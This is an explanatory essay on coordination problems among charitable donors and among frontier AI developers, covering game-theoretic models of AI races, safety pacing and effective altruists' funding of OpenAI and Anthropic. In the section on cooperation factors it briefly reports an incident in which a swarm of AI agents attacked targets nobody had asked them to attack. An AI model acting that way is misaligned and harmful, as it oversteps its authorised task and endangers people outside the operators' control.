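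Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has no fixed share. It tries to make its own least cost-effective grants about as good as GiveWell's, since otherwise it could do more good by moving money from one to the other. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) gives two reasons why GiveWell's grants had come to look better by this test. The main one was a new comparison of the two organisations' estimates, which made GiveWell's recommendations look 44 per cent more favourable. The lesser one was that other donors gave GiveWell $307 million in 2024, when it had projected $421 million, which left better opportunities unfunded. To that extent, Coefficient Giving gives more when others give less, which is a loose form of funging.

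Coefficient Giving raised the sum to $1 billion in July 2026 and at the same time halved the cost-effectiveness it required of its own global health grants. It called the increase a one-off surge and said it was betting that other funders would take over later. If other donors give GiveWell as much in 2026 as they did in 2024, the $1 billion will be about 77 per cent of the total, close to the share Hoffman suggested. The two organisations can also negotiate over a single large funding gap, as they did when they agreed to pay $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, $212 million from Coefficient Giving and $64 million from GiveWell.

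GiveWell sets its funding threshold at the level where it expects to be able to fund everything above it. Early in 2026 it lowered this from 8 to 6 times the value of its benchmark. If a small donor gives $1,000 to a programme rated at 15 times the benchmark, which GiveWell would have funded anyway, GiveWell can spend $1,000 of its own money on another programme rated at about 6. The donor's gift therefore achieves roughly what $1,000 achieves at that second programme. In 2021, when it expected to have money left over, GiveWell told donors that a gift to any of its top charities except GiveDirectly, which hands out cash, would have the same true effect.

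How much this matters depends on what the donor wants. *Despite billions of extra funding*, an article on the EA Forum, argues that small donors can do roughly as much good per dollar as large ones by funding charities the large donors would otherwise support, which frees the large donors' money for other grants. A donor who shares GiveWell's priorities therefore loses little. A donor who cares only about malaria has more reason to object, since their donation may in effect pay for vaccinations.

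### Why moving money around may change nothing

In 1986 Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed a more general version of this result. Redistributing money among the contributors to a public good does not change the total they give, as long as nobody loses more than they were already contributing, because each contributor adjusts their gift by exactly the amount they gained or lost.

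For example, suppose Ana and Ben have $90,000 each to give, and each wants the charity they share to receive as much as their own second choice, which differs between them. Each gives $30,000 to the shared charity and $60,000 to their second choice, so all three charities receive $60,000. If $20,000 moved from Ben to Ana, she would give the shared charity $50,000 and he would give it $10,000, and all three charities would still receive $60,000. If a government instead taxed each of them $20,000 and gave the money to the shared charity, each would cut their own gift to that charity to $10,000, and all three would again receive $60,000.

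The result fails once someone stops contributing. If Ana received $40,000 of Ben's money, he would give the shared charity nothing and she would give it $65,000, so its total would rise by $5,000. The result also assumes that donors care only about how much each charity receives. As Ali pointed out to GiveWell, many people get a "warm glow" from contributing personally, and they are less likely to cut their gifts when someone else gives more.

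### Donors with different values

So far, Ana and Ben have agreed on which charity is best, but effective altruists often deal with people who disagree with them. Effective altruists tend to look for neglected causes, where they expect an extra dollar to achieve more, and some in the movement argue that this is free riding. For instance, many people with different values care about climate change, so governments and foundations already spend heavily on it. An effective altruist who gives to something else for that reason benefits from their spending without adding to it.

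Suppose Ana and Ben have $1,000 each and both value work on climate change. Ana thinks AI safety is 50 per cent more valuable per dollar, and Ben thinks the same of nature conservation, but neither cares about the other's favourite. In the payoffs below, $1,000 of climate work is worth 1.

| Different favourites | Ben funds climate work | Ben funds conservation |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana funds climate work** | 2, 2 | 1, 2.5 |
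| **Ana funds AI safety** | 2.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, although both are entirely unselfish. Whatever Ben does, Ana achieves more by her own values if she funds AI safety. Yet when both fund their favourites, they end up with 1.5 each instead of the 2 they could have had.

The dilemma arises only when donors disagree fairly mildly. If *n* donors could all fund a compromise cause, and each thinks their own favourite is *r* times as good, they gain by compromising only if *r* is less than *n*. Two donors who each rate their favourite ten times as highly as climate work should fund their favourites, and compromising on climate work would benefit them only if there were at least eleven such donors. Effective altruists often believe that causes differ by a factor of ten or more. Donors who disagree strongly can still waste money on campaigns to win over each other's supporters,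 because the campaigns may cancel out. They would then gain from a truce even if they could never agree on a compromise cause.

Diminishing returns also shrink the problem. The table assumes that the last dollar given to a cause does as much good as the first. Suppose instead that each doubling of a cause's funding adds the same amount of value, and that Ana and Ben weight their favourites at 1.5 and climate work at 1. Acting separately, each gives $750 to their favourite and $250 to climate work, which therefore receives $500, compared with nothing in the first version. They would still do better to give $400 each to climate work, but the gain is equivalent to having only about 6 per cent more money, compared with 33 per cent in the first version.

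Cooperation also needs a partner who will respond. If Ana switches to climate work and Ben carries on as before, her payoff falls from 1.5 to 1. Millions of people who care about the climate are unlikely to notice what a few effective altruists do, let alone reciprocate by funding AI safety. The better argument for restraint is that people may already compromise to some extent when they try to do good, and teaching them to look for the best neglected cause could weaken that habit. 80,000 Hours recommends compromise as one of the norms that help a community coordinate.

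### Pooled funds, lotteries and trades

Small donors who agree on where money should go can still give one charity too much. In an example from *Dialogue on Donation Splitting*, the best use of $1 million is to give $700,000 to charity A and $300,000 to charity B. If every donor reasons that A is better and gives it everything, B gets nothing. Donors can avoid this by splitting each gift 70 to 30, or by tracking how much each charity has already received.

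Donors can pay into a pooled fund and let its manager decide who gets the money. Giving What We Can suggests this to people who are unsure how to divide their gifts, and Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare team recommends one such fund, the EA Animal Welfare Fund, to other donors. That fund raised more than $10 million in 2025 and aimed for $20 million in 2026, according to a post in EA Forum's *Effective giving* that cites a job advertisement. Donors evidently like it, but its growth doesn't show that its managers choose better than the donors would have. A pooled fund reduces the number of people who have to negotiate, but the giver's dilemma remains between the fund and other large donors.

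Donor lotteries, which effective altruists have run since 2016, save effort in another way. Twenty people might put in $5,000 each, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where the $100,000 goes. Each still directs $5,000 on average, but only the winner has to spend weeks on research. A donor with $100,000 can also more easily get a charity or another funder to discuss its plans. The other nineteen must accept that the winner may choose something they dislike.

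The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses software to combine several advisers' judgements. Each adviser estimates how much good successive amounts of money would do at each applicant. The software then allocates money for each adviser in turn, putting each portion where that adviser thinks it will do the most good, given what the applicants have already been allotted. The funders make the final decisions. If Ana and Ben were two such advisers with $100,000 each, they would take turns funding their shared favourite until each had paid half, then move on to their second choices. This is the fair solution to the giver's dilemma, and they would reach it without negotiating. But Ana could still gain by falsely ranking the favourite below her second choice, because Ben's money would then pay for all of it.

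Donors who disagree can make a deal. In the climate example, Ana could promise to fund climate work if Ben does the same, and both would gain. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this moral trade. Ana can ask for a receipt to check that Ben donated, but she cannot as easily tell whether he was planning to fund climate work anyway. He might also exaggerate his enthusiasm for conservation to get a better deal.

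80,000 Hours also describes a proposed market in certificates of impact. A charity would do its work first and then auction a certificate for the results, which donors could resell. Donors could express their different priorities through the prices they paid, but the idea has many complications.

### What a mistake costs

When donors fail to coordinate, the money usually still does some good. If Ana and Ben both hold back, their favourite charity gets nothing, but their second choices receive $100,000 each. They can see the mistake when the charity publishes its accounts, or sooner if they talk, and can fund it the next year if it still needs the money. Giving too much is also fairly easy to correct. GiveWell says the Against Malaria Foundation, which it first recommended in 2011, had limited room for more funding by 2013, so donors could turn to other charities.

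Delay itself need not do much harm. GiveWell considered a case in which opportunities became 10 per cent less valuable each year, a rate it thought implausibly high after counting returns from investing the money. Even then, an opportunity five times as good as giving cash would take more than 15 years to become no better than giving cash. Waiting a year to find a much better programme could therefore be worthwhile.

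These averages do not show that some losses are permanent. A small charity may close before its donors agree on who should fund it, and a child who dies of malaria this year cannot benefit from a net bought next year. GiveWell took this into account in 2015 when it advised Good Ventures to fill the most valuable funding gaps completely, even though this gave other donors less reason to give.

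## Why an AI developer gains by not slowing down

An AI developer risks more by slowing down than a donor does by giving money. It may lose customers and staff to a rival, which may build the dangerous system anyway.

### What speed brings, and who bears the risk

The first company to release a more capable model can sell it before any rival has one as good. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), it can also secure scarce chips, data and researchers ahead of its rivals and make it harder for customers to switch. Sales also attract investors, whose money pays for the next model. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion before it went public. Karpf also complains that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls only for regulation that would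 give his company an advantage. Whether or not that complaint is fair, governments tend to consult the leading companies about regulation.

A company that is a few months ahead may also be able to use its better model to pull further ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. But Askell and colleagues point out that followers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that in many industries these benefits outweigh those of going first.

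A serious accident could harm people who never bought the product, and the harm could be larger than any company or insurer could pay for. Suppose that releasing a model a month early would gain a company $2 billion but add a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 billion and its expected net gain is $1 billion. This example assumes a company that cares only about profit, which Askell and colleagues regard as a kind of worst case, since the people who run AI companies also care about what their products do to others.

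### How close the rivals are

The leading American AI companies are almost level. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI models. The previous record was 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points represent about four months of progress. Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's latest model had roughly tied its score.

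China is close behind. The best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap varies by skill. In October, Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. These figures compare models the public can use, and a company's unreleased models may be further ahead.

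A company has more to lose by slowing down when its rivals are close behind, because a delay of a few months can then lose it first place. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival states and finds that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when they are nearly level.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of this temptation. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

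Once a team wins, only its precautions matter. Its AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* measures hostility, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

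Suppose three fully hostile teams (*e* = 1) are racing with μ = 2, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If all three choose complete safety, each wins a third of the time. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, or 0.005. Winning is worth 1 more than losing, so the team gains 0.005. But in the third of cases it would have won anyway, the cut adds a 1 per cent risk of disaster, an expected loss of about 0.0033. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut, and the other teams do the same.

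As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because it is more likely to end in disaster. Teams stop cutting safety at *s* = μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams. Here *s* is two thirds, so one race in three ends in disaster. Each team's average payoff is 2/9, compared with 1/3 if all three had stayed completely safe.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

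| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0 per cent | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 3 teams, *e* = 1 | 33 per cent | 50 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 3 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 per cent | 25 per cent | 32 per cent |

Disaster becomes likelier with more teams, more hostility and, more surprisingly, more information. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is 0.3 ahead of the next team and that the two are fully hostile. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could overtake it by choosing just under 0.2, and would prefer an almost 20 per cent chance of success to letting the leader win. The leader is secure only if it cuts its safety level to 0.3, because the follower could then overtake it only by taking no precautions.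 A leader that didn't know how close its rival was might have taken more care.

There are exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, so if capability matters a great deal, adding teams can make disaster less likely because a weak team is less likely to win. And when hostility between teams is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for all teams to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own.

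### What newer models confirm and change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the result about the number of competitors. It studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects that winning would leave it worse off.

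Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much time might be lost to a race. In his model, companies choose how much of their computing power to use for improving their AI, during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Reaching the later stage sooner improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe would ruin all the companies.

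| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53 per cent |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| Four or five companies race | 15 months | 81 per cent |
| Three companies, no prize for arriving early | 55 months | 12 per cent |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6 per cent |

The common rule is the pace that would be best for the three companies together, ignoring the public's losses. Under it, they would accept another month's delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 per cent, which is the cost of waiting for their profits. A company deciding alone bears only a third of the hazard that its research adds, so it would require a reduction of 0.75 per cent. Delay also sets it back in the contest for the prize, which raises the required reduction to 8.3 per cent. It therefore turns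 down delays whose benefit to the group would be many times the cost of waiting.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. His figures therefore show what could explain such a fast race, but they don't measure a real one. The finding that competition adds risk is more robust. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, removing the prize for speed still closes 69 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule.

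The result about information holds up less well. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels only once, so a team that learns about a rival can use the knowledge only to compete harder. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Secrecy then makes it harder to sustain pacing, which means deliberately slowing development of the most capable AI, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A firm that secretly breaks the agreement can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

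In Gan's model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But in practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition may also lead firms to delay releasing a product to learn from a rival's experience. Firms are more likely to release too early when their technologies are similar, as those of today's leading developers are.

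People under competitive pressure also behave roughly as the models suggest. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which, each round, a company can advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The leader at the end wins a prize, but each unsafe choice raises the risk that the company will lose everything it has earned. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which uses the same kind of game, players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

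### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building, whatever the other does. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that the race will remain a prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing eventually leaves nothing to gain from breaking fishing limits, but a lead in AI stays valuable, rivals can't easily see each other's progress, and the race may be decided only once.

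AI Impacts, a research group, has pointed out that many people can build AI very fast even when speed is not in their own interest. The pace of AI companies therefore does not show that they gain from it, since they may have misjudged their incentives.

The main argument against treating the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma is that a disaster would also hit the winner. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post, uses a simple model to show this. Suppose Ana and Ben each run an AI company. If both pause, each gets 0. If one builds a powerful AI and it works, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets −10. If it goes wrong, both get −90. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the winner's AI matters. With a 5 per cent chance of disaster, a company that builds alone gets 5 on average and the other gets −14. If both build, each gets −4.5 on average.

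| 5 per cent risk | Ben pauses | Ben builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **Ana builds** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20 per cent chance of disaster, it becomes an assurance game.

| 20 per cent risk | Ben pauses | Ben builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **Ana builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Ana now wants to pause if Ben pauses, but she would still build if he builds. She should pause if she thinks he is more than 44 per cent likely to do so. The game changes in this way when the risk of disaster reaches *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the loss in a disaster. Here that is 10/100, or 10 per cent. If a disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1 per cent. It does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race.

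Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the international race a trust dilemma, because the assumptions that make winning attractive also make racing extremely dangerous. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), cooperation between two countries becomes more stable once the perceived harm from rushing exceeds the advantage of being first.

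Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of risk that determine whether racing or pacing is stable. In one of their examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If the effective rate of disaster from racing is below 0.5, pacing cannot last. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable, as in an assurance game. Above 1, only pacing is stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

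#### When developers disagree about the risk

This assumes that Ana and Ben agree on the risk. Suppose Ana thinks it is 20 per cent and Ben thinks it is 5. Ben will build regardless of what Ana does, because he believes the payoffs in the first table apply. Ana knows this, so she expects −18 if she builds and −26 if she pauses, and she builds too. She would have paused if Ben had, so a single developer who thinks the risk is low can start a race.

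The heads of AI companies seem to disagree about the chance of disaster. According to the LessWrong post, Amodei and Elon Musk have put it at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance only just reaches the threshold for slowing down.

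Each may also believe that their own company is the more careful one. Suppose Ana and Ben each put the risk at 5 per cent if they win and 30 per cent if the other does. Each then expects 5 from building alone, −14.5 if both build, and −34 from pausing while the other builds. This puts them back in a prisoner's dilemma, although an outsider who put the risk at 30 per cent whoever won would see an assurance game. More evidence about how powerful models fail could bring their estimates closer together, but a developer might still think that only other companies' models would fail in those ways.

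#### When the race has already started

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, replies that fear of a shared disaster will not restrain anyone once a race is under way. If a rival is going to deploy its AI regardless, the disaster threatens a developer whether or not it deploys its own, so the size of the disaster does not affect its decision. The second table shows the same effect. If Ben builds, Ana gets −18 by building and −26 by pausing. The difference of 8 comes entirely from her chance of winning, and would still be 8 if a disaster meant a loss of 900 instead of 90.

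But the size of the disaster still matters if Ben might pause, so Tan's argument explains why a race is hard to leave, but not why it had to start. The argument also assumes that a second racer adds no risk. If Ana joining the race raised the chance of disaster from 20 to 30 per cent, she would get −27 by racing and −26 by pausing, so she would do better to pause even if Ben didn't. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that competition adds risk, since each team cuts safety in response to the others.

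#### Stopping and slowing down

The tables include only two choices, building or pausing, but developers mostly choose how fast to go. Going slightly faster adds only a little risk, most of which falls on others, while the developer keeps any advantage it gains. In Gan's model, companies would break a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace, because each would gain by speeding up again. Ana and Ben might both prefer stopping completely to racing, but each might still break a promise to go 10 per cent slower.

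This makes pacing harder to sustain than the assurance-game argument suggests. One company also achieves little by keeping the promise alone. Gan finds that when one company adopts the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace, so total risk falls much less than if the rule bound them all.

### Five factors that help companies cooperate

Askell and colleagues asked what would make companies more likely to cooperate on safety, whichever game they are in. Let *p* be the chance that the other company will cooperate. A company's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. It should cooperate if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. People could try to change any of these five terms. The table applies them to today's leading AI companies.

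| Factor | What helps | The race in late 2026 | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (*p*) | Each expects the other to cooperate | Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported Amodei's call for pacing, but saying so cost them little, and companies can't see each other's unreleased models | Weak |
| Shared upside (*a*) | Both gain a lot from cooperating | Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk | Helps |
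| Exposure (*b*) | Cooperating alone costs little | The leaders are so close that a few months' delay could cost a company first place | Hurts |
| Advantage (*c*) | Defecting alone gains little | A company could take the lead, though downloadable models may catch up within months | Hurts, perhaps not for long |
| Shared downside (*d*) | Both lose a lot if both defect | A disaster could ruin every company, but their leaders disagree about how likely it is | Helps those who expect it |

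The evidence on shared downside changed in 2026. Amodei proposed slowing down because of the recent acceleration and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He said every company should act as if the incident had happened to it. If his rivals agree, their situation will be closer to the second table than the first.

The factors also affect one another. In the second table, Ana needs to be at least 44 per cent sure that Ben will pause before she does. If someone could reduce what she loses by pausing alone from 26 to 22, for example by compensating her for lost business, 29 per cent would be enough. If Ben knew this, he would have more reason to expect her to pause, though distrust can spread in the same way.

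When AI companies are close behind one another, a company that slows down can be overtaken quickly, but one that breaks an agreement to slow down may not stay ahead for long. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the gains from racing, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race too. A three-month commercial lead is worth much less than the permanent dominance assumed in some models, though it might be enough to secure that dominance if AI soon does most of the work of improving AI.

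### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei has long argued that competition can also make companies safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how this "Race to the Top" is supposed to work. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and some job candidates choose the company because of it. Amodei asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect, and rivals can copy any safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

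Suppose a practice costs each company 2, and a company that has it when its rival doesn't wins staff worth 3 from that rival.

| Race to the Top | Ben adopts the practice | Ben does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana adopts the practice** | −2, −2 | 1, −3 |
| **Ana does not** | −3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ana does better by adopting the practice whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. So both adopt it, and each ends up 2 worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the companies lose and the public gains. It resembles a price war, which Askell and colleagues give as an example of a collective action problem that benefits customers.

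If the practice cost 5, however, neither company would adopt it. Ana would end up with −2 instead of 0 if she adopted it alone, and with −5 instead of −3 if she followed Ben. The Race to the Top should therefore spread practices that are visible and fairly cheap, such as publishing risk reports. Delaying a new model for a long time costs far more, so the delay would have to attract a great many recruits to be worthwhile.

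Amodei also acknowledges that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but that being ahead accelerates the field. He says that Anthropic has made mistakes in balancing the two, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. *Two Anthropics*, a critical blog post, doubts that the balance can hold, because rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor.

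The same post questions the evidence that rivals have copied Anthropic. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks resemble Anthropic's, but similar companies under similar pressure from regulators might have developed them independently. Amodei's account of recruitment is more specific: he describes other companies changing their attitude soon after hearing from candidates. But he heads the company that gets the credit under this theory. An independent test would have to compare when each company adopted a practice with when it began to lose candidates over it.

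Karpf believes that Amodei's concern about safety is sincere but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. In the models above, sincerity would not be enough anyway, because a company that slows down alone gives up its lead without stopping the others. Amodei's proposals reflect this. Anthropic would let in outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, but limits on the pace of progress would need coordination across the industry. He expects some forms of coordination to require government support because they are legally difficult.

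## Funders and employees with a stake in AI companies

Effective altruists helped build two of the companies that would now have to slow down. They gave OpenAI money when it was a small non-profit, supplied most of Anthropic's early capital, and took jobs at both.

### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years, with no shares in return. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director.

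Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the funder expected the grant's main benefit to come from the partnership with OpenAI, more than from the research it would fund. Open Philanthropy wanted to get close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It also thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

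Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must be getting something else, and that the obvious candidate was approval from a funder known for worrying about AI.

Effective altruists later argued on the EA Forum about whether the $30 million grant had sped OpenAI up. A defender of the grant, who had reviewed the correspondence and spoken to Karnofsky, thought OpenAI would certainly have started without it and would probably just have raised its next round before 2019. A sceptic modelled the research as a series of $1 million experiments, each with a 1 per cent chance of a breakthrough. In that model, increasing OpenAI's funding from $100 million to $130 million would raise its chance of at least one breakthrough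 from 63 to 73 per cent. The defender replied that OpenAI's first backers had offered up to $1 billion, so it could have found another $30 million. If that is right, the grant mostly replaced money that OpenAI would have got from other backers.

Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). The defender said that he had encouraged the company's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to show what any one director changed.

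### The first investors in Anthropic

By 2021 the Amodeis and several colleagues had left OpenAI, partly because they thought it took safety too lightly, and founded Anthropic. In May Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Anthropic then raised $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, which SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates to 29 April 2022. FTX paid $500 million for non-voting shares. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy managers sold the stake in stages during 2024, for about $1.3 billion in total, to help repay its customers.

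In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, Tallinn said he invested to "displace money that doesn't care", but he also worried that one more company would speed up the race. Instead of joining Anthropic's board, he argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at Open Philanthropy. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Anthropic didn't sign, saying that it never signs petitions. Tallinn still considered it the most safety-conscious developer, but he told Semafor that "Plan A failed" and that governments should cap the computing power used to train new models.

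Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or bias his own judgement of them. Tallinn accepted this as a fair criticism of his own policy but gave three reasons for keeping it. First, well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found it elsewhere. Second, the more his investments earn, the more he can give away. Third, AI shares are a hedge, because they should do best if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work needs his money most. He admits that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the money may come too late if AI arrives very soon.

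The movement also supplied AI companies with people. Pollard reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, recalls sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students and discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. For years, 80,000 Hours has recommended jobs at Anthropic to engineers. Anthropic had about 40 staff in April 2022 and now has 5,300.

### The argument for taking part

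Most effective altruists who funded AI companies or went to work for them reasoned that someone would build very powerful AI whether or not careful people helped, and that it would go better if careful people were among the leaders. They also thought that funders and employees of a leading company could influence what it does.

Even if someone was always going to build powerful AI, careful people may have made it arrive sooner. Critics within the movement point out that Google had invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, but fully committed to such models only after ChatGPT alarmed its leaders. At OpenAI, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, while many colleagues doubted the idea or preferred to scale up gradually. Christiano has defended the early speed, arguing that if progress had been slower, chips would have accumulated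 and someone could later have used them to make a sudden and more dangerous leap. The critics answer that manufacturers made so many chips partly because AI companies wanted them.

Whether careful people make the race safer by joining it depends on how rivals respond. Suppose two companies are racing, and whichever wins has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A third company joins whose AI would carry a 5 per cent risk, and all three are equally likely to win. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls from 20 to 15 per cent. But if the extra competition makes the first two companies hurry, raising their risk from 20 to 30 per cent, the overall risk rises to about 22 per cent. The newcomer increases the overall risk if its rivals' risk rises above 27.5 per cent.

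Anthropic's early conduct fits both accounts. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but held it back for safety research. A year later it told investors it planned to spend $1 billion on a model ten times as capable as any then available. Some safety research also had commercial uses. Christiano, Amodei and others developed a method of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make it do what people want, and the method also made chatbots much easier to sell.

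Early investors and outside donors have found influence over Anthropic hard to keep, and they have little formal power. Muehlhauser left the company's board in 2024. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company went public, its seven founders jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can choose a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

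Employees can also leave. Anthropic's founders had senior posts at OpenAI, decided they didn't have enough influence there, and started a rival. OpenAI's founders had distrusted Google, which owned DeepMind. Both times, people who were worried about the leading company created another competitor.

### Why Lightcone closed its offices

Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, opened shared offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related causes. About 500 to 600 people used them, including guests. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. In January 2023 Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, and his colleague Ben Pace told members that the offices would close in March.

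Habryka had assumed that the community around the offices was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, and that helping it grow would therefore do good. He had doubted this for some time, and FTX's collapse made him doubt it more. He thought the community and its ideas had contributed substantially to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably made advanced AI arrive sooner, though he was quite uncertain about this. He didn't think Anthropic's plan was bound to fail, but it depended on trusting the company's leaders, and he said he could judge their character only slightly better than that of FTX's leaders. Without that trust, supporting Anthropic meant only "adding another player to an AI arms race".

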